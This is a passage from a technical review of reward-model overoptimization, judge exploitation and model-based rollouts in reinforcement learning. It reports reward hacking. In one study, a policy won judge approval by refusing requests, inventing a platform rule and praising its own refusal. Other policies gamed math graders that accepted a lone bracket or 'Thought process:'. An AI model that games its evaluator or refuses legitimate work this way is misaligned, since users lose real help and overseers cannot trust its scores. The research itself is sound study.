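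For any positive constants, the gain on this curve falls to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at the peak, and the curve is fairly flat around the peak. Half the peak's divergence yields 95% of the maximum gain, and twice the peak's divergence yields 92%.

However, the peak's location is very sensitive to the constants. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 nats to 106. A developer who misestimates β slightly could therefore miss the peak by a wide margin. Because the curve is so flat near the peak, stopping too early usually does less harm than stopping too late. For best-of-n sampling, the peak lies at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at four times the divergence at the peak.

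Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error. Independent noise, as in the Gaussian example, lowers α, so the gold score rises more slowly than the evaluator's score. They attribute most of β to errors the evaluator makes outside its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the labelled responses, the evaluator may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

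Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. The number of gold comparisons also matters, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the peak as a function of it. The size of the policy made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

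At the same divergence, runs with a KL penalty scored higher on the small reward model than runs without one, but their gold score was no better. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as ending the run sooner would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more generally, a penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not make the reward model's errors along the way any less harmful.

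KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach similar scores, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be unsafe for the other.

The gold labels in all these experiments came from a reward model with perfectly consistent preferences. That model had the same architecture as the models trained to imitate it, so it and its imitators may have shared mistakes that real annotators would have caught. The formulas also leave out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

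### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO does not prevent exploitation, even though it needs no separate evaluator to score new text. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

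As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the best version often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data aren't enough to choose between the two shapes.

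This happens because a set of comparisons doesn't determine how much probability a policy should give to responses outside it. Suppose the reference gives responses A and B the same probability, and the dataset contains one label that prefers A and one that prefers B. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely then minimizes the DPO loss. That could mean 50% each, or 1% each with the remaining 98% on a third response that appears in no comparison. The loss is the same in both cases, even though the second policy mostly writes untested text. In a small artificial problem, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods shift probability from the labelled sequences to sequences outside the dataset.

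The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or no decline under IPO. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the policy's size hardly mattered. A likely explanation is that DPO derives the reward from the policy's own probabilities, so making the policy larger also makes the evaluator larger.

Length was the most obvious feature that the policies exaggerated, and smaller models relied on it more. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the policies must have exaggerated other features too.

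### Exploitation of current judges

In deployed models, exploitation can look harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its GPT-5 models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures to a reward signal that favoured such words, which was used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

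Controlled experiments have measured how much a policy exploits a judge's errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge decided which criteria of a medical rubric each answer met, and a panel of stronger models checked its decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score from the panel peaked at training step 200. Among the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders. The rise was similar for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the policy was still improving at the end of the run, although the judge still credited some criteria that the panel rejected.

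Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The gold source, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate it. The policies were three instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the judge scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned close to 9 points from it, while their gold score fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and let the gold score peak higher, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

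With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising along with the judge's, but the best-scoring policy earned its high scores by refusing requests. It invented a platform rule that supposedly forbade the request, then added a note praising the refusal. All of the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected followed this pattern. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy won 89.6% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trick persisted even after the researchers rewrote the gold model's instructions to describe it.

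The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and they may also have picked up its blind spots. With reasoning judges that had not seen this reasoning, the judge score rose and the gold score fell, which is the ordinary pattern. Simulations that use a large model in place of people have a serious problem, because a policy can exploit that model and raise the gold score with responses that no person would want.

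A judge's agreement with the gold source on a fixed test set poorly predicted how reliable it would be when a policy trained against it. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement, and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. But the gold score collapsed only for the policy trained against the larger judge.

Policies do not exploit every flaw in a judge. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines which flaw a policy exploits first when a judge checks answers to mathematics problems. Such judges sometimes accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. The paper predicts the first exploit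 by multiplying how often the policy already produces each such output by how often the judge accepts it. The output with the highest product came first in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only 6.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each response with others to the same problem, and on a hard problem often only a response that uses a trick earns a reward, so the algorithm strongly reinforces it. Lyu and colleagues also had to teach the policy these tricks before training began. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and the control runs without this teaching showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

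## Why short model rollouts help, and when they fail

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller played whole games inside a learned simulation, so it had up to 2,100 steps in which to exploit the simulation's errors. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses simulated rollouts of only a few steps. Each rollout starts from a state that the agent visited in the real environment.

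### How MBPO works

MBPO applies Dyna to continuous actions, such as turning the joints of a simulated robot. Its dynamics model is an ensemble of seven neural networks. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and the reward, with a variance for each predicted number. The networks train on different random resamples of the real data, so their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, as with SEA's heads. MBPO picks a network at random for each imagined step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any single network.

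Training repeats this loop:

1. MBPO fits the ensemble to all real transitions collected so far.
2. The agent takes a real step with its current policy and stores the transition.
3. MBPO draws 400 stored states at random. From each one, the current policy acts for k steps in the ensemble, where k is the rollout length.
4. The policy trains on the imagined transitions, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step.
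5. After 1,000 real steps, the loop returns to step 1.

The updates in step 4 use an existing algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). It trains the policy together with a second network, the critic, which estimates how much discounted reward will follow an action. SAC can also train on real transitions alone, and running it that way shows how well the same learner does without synthetic data.

Starting rollouts from stored states is called branching, and it allows rollouts to be short even when the task is long. An agent that always started at the beginning would need 900 imagined steps to practise the 901st, and by then the predictions might have little to do with reality. With branching, the agent can start from a stored state and practise that step directly. The drawback is that older policies collected many of the stored states, and the current policy might never reach them.

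### Three bounds on the real return

Janner and colleagues prove three lower bounds on η, the policy's discounted return in the real environment. All three depend on two quantities. The model error ε_m measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth on states visited by the policy that collected the data. The policy shift ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from that older one. Both are total variation distances, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the earlier example, the policy's probabilities went from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.88 and 0.12, which is a shift of 0.38.

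Theorem 4.1 covers rollouts that run through the model from beginning to end. If η̂ is the return in the model and r_max the largest possible reward, then

η ≥ η̂ − [2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ)]

If training raises the imagined return by more than the bracketed term, the real return must rise too. But that term is usually far too large for training to exceed. With γ = 0.9, r_max = 1, ε_m = 0.01 and ε_π = 0.1, it is 41.8, while no policy can earn a return above 10.

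Theorem 4.2 covers branched rollouts. Here η_branch is the return when the old policy acts in the real environment up to the branching point and the current policy then acts for k steps in the model:

η ≥ η_branch − 2 r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π / (1 − γ) + k (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)]

The terms with powers of γ account for the error from relying on an older policy's states, and they shrink as the rollout gets longer. The last term accounts for the error from relying on the model, and it grows with every step. To find the best k, we compare the bracket at k + 1 with the bracket at k. The extra step reduces the γ terms by γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) and increases the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ). Since γ^k is never above 1, the increase is always at least twice the reduction. The bound is therefore lowest at k = 0, which means not using the model.

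This recommendation comes from the very pessimistic assumption that the model cannot generalize. The theorem uses the model's error only on the old policy's states and allows for an increase of 2ε_π under the new policy. To test how well models generalize, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data, kept changing the policy without retraining the models, and measured the models' error under each new policy. The error grew with the KL divergence from the original policy. Training on more data reduced the error on the original policy's states and slowed its growth as the policy changed.

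Theorem 4.3 uses this measured error under the current policy, ε_m′:

η ≥ η_branch − 2 r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m′ / (1 − γ)]

The same comparison now gives a simple rule. One more imagined step improves the bound as long as

γ^k ε_π > ε_m′

The first step therefore helps only if the model's error is smaller than the policy shift. The table shows the best rollout lengths for γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.1.

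| Model error under the current policy (ε_m′) | Best k | Bracket at k = 0 | Bracket at best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 or 1 (tie) | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, the seventh step still helps, because 0.9⁶ × 0.1 is 0.053, but the eighth does not, because 0.9⁷ × 0.1 is 0.048. In the last row, using the model for one step is no better than not using it.

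Janner and colleagues approximate ε_m′ as ε_m plus a slope times ε_π. If ε_m is 0.01, the three rows correspond to slopes of 0, 0.4 and 0.9, whereas the assumption behind Theorem 4.2 amounts to a slope of 2. Whether the model is worth using therefore depends on how well it generalizes to the new policy.

The theorem still does not give a practical way to choose k. In the second row, the full penalty is 2 × 8.3 = 16.6, which is again more than the highest possible return. The best k also depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a model error one tenth of the policy shift, the best k would be 230 steps, far more than worked well in the experiments.

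### What the experiments found

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated locomotion tasks with 1,000-step episodes. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO learned the one-legged Hopper task from the equivalent of 14 minutes of experience, and the two-legged Walker2d task from 40 minutes. Its final performance was close to that of the best model-free methods.

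On Hopper, the best schedule kept the rollout length, k, at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps, then raised it steadily to 15 by step 100,000 as the model gained data. On other tasks, k stayed at 1 or rose to 25. On Hopper, keeping k at 1 throughout still gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the researchers judged the model accurate enough for that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from effectively.

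Most of MBPO's gain in learning speed came from the imagined data, although it also updates the policy far more often than SAC normally does. When the researchers ran SAC on real data with the same range of updates per real step, it learned only slightly faster than usual.

The experiments showed little sign of model exploitation. On Hopper, the policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas the learned Doom game overestimated them.

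The number of imagined samples per real one depends on whether we count what the model generates or what the policy trains on. With 400 rollouts per real step, MBPO generates 400 imagined transitions per real one when the rollout length k is 1, and 10,000 when k is 25. Sutton's maze agent used at most 100. In the reimplementation in *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), the policy makes 20 updates per real step, each on a batch of 256 transitions, 95% of them imagined. It therefore trains on 4,864 imagined samples and 256 real ones per real step, a ratio of 19 to 1. In preference training, this would be a gold share of 0.05. Even so, the policy trains on each real transition about 256 times on average.

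### Where imagined data stops helping

*Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) branched short rollouts from real states three years before MBPO did. The rollouts lasted 10 steps for a simulated arm reaching for a target and 5 for a gripper. With them, the agents needed between a fifth and a half as much real data. This worked only with simple linear models of the dynamics, refitted every five episodes to the latest data. Neural network models removed the benefit, probably because they needed more data than the agent had collected.

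On the gripper task, Gu and colleagues switched off the imagined rollouts after 130 episodes, or 20,000 real steps. Performance dipped briefly and then improved again. Continuing the rollouts once the policy was good risked making learning diverge. They observed that most of the benefit comes early, while the policy is still poor, and treated imagined data as a way to pretrain the policy with fewer real steps.

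MBPO does the reverse on Hopper and lengthens its rollouts as training goes on, which is justified because its ensemble keeps improving as real data accumulates. A linear model, by contrast, has limited capacity, so a policy can improve until the model is no longer accurate enough to help it. In both cases, the right amount of imagined data depends on how good the model is compared with the current policy, and this changes during training.

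Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found a more serious problem. They confirmed that MBPO with one-step rollouts beats SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark collection that Janner and colleagues had used. They then ran the same code with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar bodies and the same physics engine. MBPO at best matched SAC on these tasks. On six of the 15, it never improved on a random policy, while SAC learned all six. A second Dyna-style method, built on a different base algorithm, failed on the same six tasks but worked once the researchers removed its model-generated data.

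Compounding errors can't explain this, because every rollout was a single step long. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil looked for other causes:

- **Model error.** They divided the size of the model's error by the size of the true values it was predicting. This ratio fell well below 25% on all the Gym tasks but stayed above 25% on the six failed ones. On the two hopper tasks it was above 100%, so predicting zero for everything would have been more accurate.
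- **The share of imagined data.** On the two tasks where they varied it, a larger share led to lower returns. On humanoid-stand, in which a humanoid body learns to stand up, even a very small share did severe damage.
- **A perfect model.** They replaced the ensemble with the simulator itself, which removed all model error. MBPO now learned on tasks where it had failed, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not consistently beat SAC.
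- **The critic.** On some tasks, its estimates fell far below the true returns. A standard technique for stabilizing them reduced the problem without making MBPO competitive.
- **Loss of the ability to learn.** Periodically resetting the policy and critic helped on three of the six tasks. But the same resets helped SAC too, and SAC stayed ahead.
- **Settings.** The researchers tried 174 combinations in 441 runs on two tasks, and none worked consistently.

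They concluded that the problem was fundamental to this group of methods, but not to all Dyna methods. DreamerV3, which also trains its policy on imagined experience, performs very well on the DeepMind tasks.

The same two researchers revised that diagnosis within a year. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), they traced most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its dynamics model. First, the model learns to predict the next state and the reward together, with a single loss. On the DeepMind tasks, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and can be small compared with the other numbers the model predicts, so the loss hardly penalizes errors in the reward. On humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards near zero for transitions whose true rewards were much higher. These false rewards appeared in 95% of the training samples, and the critic learned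 to predict almost no return from any action. Second, the model predicts the change in the state instead of the new state itself, which made its predictions on these tasks much less certain.

To repair MBPO, the researchers rescaled each predicted quantity separately and had the model predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks classed as failures in the follow-up, and it kept its lead on Gym. It still failed on the two hopper tasks, partly, it seems, because of a contact sensor whose readings jump abruptly. When the researchers removed the sensor, MBPO matched SAC on one of the two. Two variants of MBPO that reject uncertain imagined transitions also failed on humanoid-stand until the researchers made the same two changes to them.

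It is a little surprising that MBPO beat SAC with a repaired model when it often had not with a perfect one. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, which may partly explain this. The follow-up is encouraging for synthetic data in general, but it also shows that short rollouts are not enough on their own, since a faulty reward predictor ruined training even at k = 1. That is a concern for preference training, where the reward predictor is the whole model.

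No single share of imagined data suits every method. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) used only 5% imagined data in each batch, the reverse of MBPO's proportions, on the hardest DeepMind tasks, which involve humanoid and dog bodies. To generate this data, the method starts from a stored state, lets the current policy choose an action, and predicts one step. Otherwise, the critic has to estimate the value of actions that no earlier policy tried in that state, and its estimates are often too high. As the number of updates per real step rose, training on the dog tasks remained stable or improved with the imagined data, while performance stagnated or got worse without it. The benefit almost vanished when the imagined actions were random instead of chosen by the current policy, and smaller dynamics models helped less.

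### When longer rollouts work better

Short rollouts have a cost of their own. A critic has to estimate all the reward that comes after the last imagined step, and that estimate can be worse than the model's predictions. For a rollout of H steps, the estimated value of the first action is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H × (critic's estimate for the final state)

With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) relies on this effect. Its agent learns from a fixed dataset without pessimism, so only the long rollouts keep the critic from overrating untested actions. Rollouts of 64 to 512 steps worked, while short ones failed because the critic's estimates became far too high. Across 33 datasets,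 the method performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods and set new records on 7. It still starts rollouts from real states and ends them when the model becomes too uncertain.

Longer rollouts also help when success comes only at the end of a task. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that longer rollouts produced better robot policies over the whole range it tested. It suggests that short rollouts from early states often end before the robot can succeed, giving the policy nothing to learn from.

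The best rollout length also depends on what the model predicts well. *DRILL* (2026) compares three ways of training a robot's world model on the long tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives the resulting policies' average scores over five runs.

| Rollout length | WMPO | DRILL-VWI | DRILL-IMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| 100 | 58.0 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
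| 200 | 49.8 | 70.5 | 78.6 |

WMPO did best with the shortest rollouts and DRILL-IMG with 100-step rollouts, and all three methods got worse at 200 steps. WMPO's model reproduced the pixels of the camera image more accurately, but DRILL-IMG's model was better at predicting progress on the task, which mattered more for the policy's performance.

A single method can need rollouts of two lengths. In *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025) first run the model for 20 steps to reach states typical of the current policy. From those states, they run it for 5 more steps to calculate the policy update, because a longer second rollout would make the update too noisy.

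### What carries over to preference training

The most useful part of MBPO's theory for preference training is the choice between learning from real data that an older policy collected (k = 0) and learning from fresh data that contains model error (k = 1). Developers of language models face a similar choice between old gold-labelled pairs and new responses with silver labels. As the discount factor approaches zero, which is the case for single responses, the rule from Theorem 4.3 allows at most one imagined step, and only if the model's error on the current policy's data (ε_m′) is smaller than the policy's shift since the real data was collected (ε_π). By analogy, silver labels are worth using when the evaluator's errors on the current policy's responses do less harm than training on outdated pairs.

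MBPO's first requirement is to start from real data. Single-response training already does this, since only the label is predicted. For agents that act in a learned simulator, developers can start sessions from recorded states, including states late in a task.

The second requirement is to limit how far the model extrapolates. MBPO's rollout lengths, its 19-to-1 ratio and the numbers in its theorems are little help in setting that limit for language models. The theorems measure policy shift by total variation, which can't exceed 1. Janner and colleagues convert from KL divergence using Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation at √(KL/2). This bound reaches 1 at 2 nats, so it is uninformative from there upward, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments went to about 10 nats. Developers therefore have to find a limit on divergence by experiment. They can use Janner and colleagues'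 way of measuring generalization, which is to freeze the evaluator, let the policy move, and track the evaluator's error on the new responses. Repeating this with evaluators trained on different numbers of gold labels would show how much further the policy can move with each additional batch of labels.

The third requirement is a baseline without synthetic data. MBPO had been widely used for five years before Barkley and Fridovich-Keil showed how often it performed worse than SAC outside its original benchmarks. In preference training, this baseline needs no extra training labels, because developers can run DPO on the same gold-labelled pairs that trained the evaluator. They need new gold labels only to compare the two finished policies. The baseline should get as many updates as the policy trained on silver labels, as in Janner and colleagues' test, so that the effect of extra training isn't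 mistaken for a benefit of synthetic data. Developers also have to compare the policies separately on each kind of task, since an evaluator that helps with summaries may do harm on code.

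## How far a policy may move on a fixed evaluator

MBPO limits its reliance on an imperfect dynamics model by capping the rollout length, and the best length grows as the model becomes more accurate. In preference training, the equivalent limit is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that developers allow while training against one fixed evaluator. An evaluator trained on more gold labels should support a larger budget, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula linking the two. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

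### A ceiling that depends on the number of gold labels

Their model starts with a large collection of possible responses. The gold reward of each is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being a possible answer to a given prompt. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompts that will come up later. The reference policy chooses among the possible answers without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the M labels, but its average KL divergence from the reference must not exceed K nats. Its gain over μ is then at most

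σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the divergence budget and M is the number of gold comparisons. What annotators reveal about one response is useful for a fraction p of all prompts.

With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the second term is ln 2,001, or 7.6. A budget of 2 nats limits the gain to 2.0σ. The limit rises to 3.9σ at 7.6 nats and is still 3.9σ at 50 nats. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let K grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the labels' information unused, and a larger one lets the policy keep raising the evaluator's score after the labels can no longer support further gain.

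This budget grows very slowly. The table uses p = 0.1 and the low estimate of $1.30 per human label from Banerjee and colleagues.

| Gold comparisons (M) | Cost | ln(1 + 2pM), in nats | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,300 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | $130,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |
| 1,000,000 | $1.3 million | 12.2 | 4.9σ |

Doubling M adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many comparisons the developers already have. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only 4%. To double the largest gain possible with 10,000, they would need about 80 trillion.

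The formula is better at predicting this growth than at setting the budget, because nobody can measure p directly and a tenfold error in p shifts the budget by 2.3 nats. The ceiling is also higher than the gain Aouad and colleagues prove a policy can achieve. They use the M comparisons to rank about √(2M) responses completely, which for 10,000 comparisons means 141 responses. For large budgets and datasets, the gain then approaches σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). At p = 0.1, the logarithm is 2.6, so the theory does not determine where the limit lies between 2.6 and 7.6 nats.

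*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar selection problem and also finds that an intermediate limit is best. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues almost any fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Constraining its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

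### Why the ceiling holds

The proof bounds the gain once by the divergence and once by the data.

For the divergence, it uses a standard inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the reference's, and let f be t × (reward − μ) for some positive number t. The reference chooses blindly, so its rewards are ordinary Gaussian draws, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. If Δ is the trained policy's gain, then

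tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and so Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the data, we count responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are possible answers to a new prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others earns μ on average. The policy therefore can't beat an imaginary rival that knows the exact reward of every relevant response in the dataset and takes the best one, or settles for μ if all of them are worse. Call the rival's gain Z. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over the relevant responses, its average is at most

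1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of this. Dividing by t and again choosing the best t shows that the average of Z is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The imaginary rival knows the exact rewards, so the ceiling would still apply even if every comparison included both responses' exact rewards. Raising the ceiling requires comparisons that cover more responses, since better labels can only bring a policy closer to it.

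The theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why the gold score eventually falls. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the evaluator scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels. Every policy's average score then equals its average gold reward, so the overoptimization seen with real evaluators never occurs.

### Whether silver labels can raise the ceiling

The proof by Aouad and colleagues has a clear consequence for silver labels, which they do not discuss. Suppose an evaluator learns about gold rewards only from the M gold comparisons and then labels ten million new pairs. Those silver labels depend only on the gold comparisons, the text of the new pairs and perhaps some random numbers, so someone with the gold comparisons could generate all ten million labels without learning anything more about the gold rewards.

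A policy trained on both kinds of label therefore still chooses based on the gold comparisons, and a response outside them still has an expected reward of μ. The ceiling is unchanged, with M counting only gold comparisons. In the example with 10,000 gold comparisons, it remains at 3.9σ. A developer who also counted the silver labels in M would get a budget of 14.5 nats instead of 7.6.

Silver labels can still help a policy get closer to the ceiling. Asghari and colleagues' policy learned more from an evaluator's predictions than from the gold labels the evaluator was trained on, which suggests that training directly on gold labels doesn't use all the information in them. *West-of-N* (2024) uses silver labels to make a reward model more relevant to the current policy. A preference model trained on the initial labelled data labels pairs of the policy's own responses, and a new reward model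 is trained on those labels. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) proves that synthetic pairs can improve a reward model under certain conditions. The proof compares two ways of training on the same gold data, while the ceiling applies to the best possible way, so the two results are consistent.

The argument fails for an AI judge that learned relevant things in pretraining. It may spot a false step in a proof or a dangerous dose in medical advice even if no annotator ever compared similar responses. The expected reward of a response outside the gold dataset is then no longer μ, so the bound based on M doesn't hold. The bound based on K still holds, because it applies wherever the policy's information comes from. Such a judge can raise the gain above what the gold labels alone would support, but only to the extent that its verdicts match people's on the responses in question.

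*DeDPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, takes silver labels both from the scores implied by the policy's own probabilities and from a pretrained vision-language model. The policy's own labels mostly repeat what it has already learned, while the vision-language model can add outside knowledge. For text, this difference is smaller because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models too. A reward model built on a much stronger language model than the policy may well add knowledge that its gold labels lack.

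### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the gold model in place of human judges. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter model, and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained evaluators of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used best-of-n sampling to find the highest average gold score each evaluator could achieve.

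If the formula is right, this peak should rise linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest evaluator, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, a line in ln M 99.0%, a line in √M 80.3%, and a line in M 57.1%. The first two fits are too close to choose between. For the two larger evaluators trained on noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M.

The researchers also added noise to the labels by sampling them from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them. The share explained fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and ln M now fitted slightly better for the smallest evaluator. They suggest that with noisy labels, larger datasets are needed to see the predicted pattern clearly.

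The researchers did not train a policy in these experiments. They either picked the best response or reweighted the 8,192 responses by e^(score/β), which imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. They also used no human labels. The fits describe the height of the peak rather than the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the advice about K only indirectly. Best-of-n sampling with 8,192 responses reaches only 8.0 nats, so the experiment would miss any peak at a higher divergence.

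The datasets with more comparisons also covered more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from greater variety. None of the test responses appeared in a training comparison. Taken literally, the theory would predict no gain on them, because it treats every response's reward as independent. The gain must come from similarities between responses, which the theory represents with the single number p.

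Developers can still use the predicted growth as a rule of thumb. If the gold score peaks at 5 nats with 10,000 comparisons, they can plan for at most about 5.7 nats with 20,000, then check that estimate. They need to measure the first peak with their own training method, because KL divergences aren't comparable between methods.

### When a small KL divergence hides a large error

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the σ√(2K) limit also holds for non-Gaussian rewards if their tails under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme rewards are at least as rare as under some Gaussian. With heavier tails, a KL limit can fail completely.

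Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. They prove that if an evaluator's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. One can build such a policy by raising the reference policy's probability of scoring above some threshold t to 5/t. Responses above t then contribute at least 5 points to the average score. The table gives the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and for an exponential tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

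| Threshold (t) | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 nats | 4.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.01 nats | 5.0 nats |

With a heavy tail and a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives a greatly overrated response once in every 200 and otherwise behaves like the reference. The evaluator's scores improve by a large amount, but the responses are no better than before, and the KL divergence is close to zero.

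The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary chatbot responses looked roughly Gaussian. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored about 1.9 points above the average, but the reference policy was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

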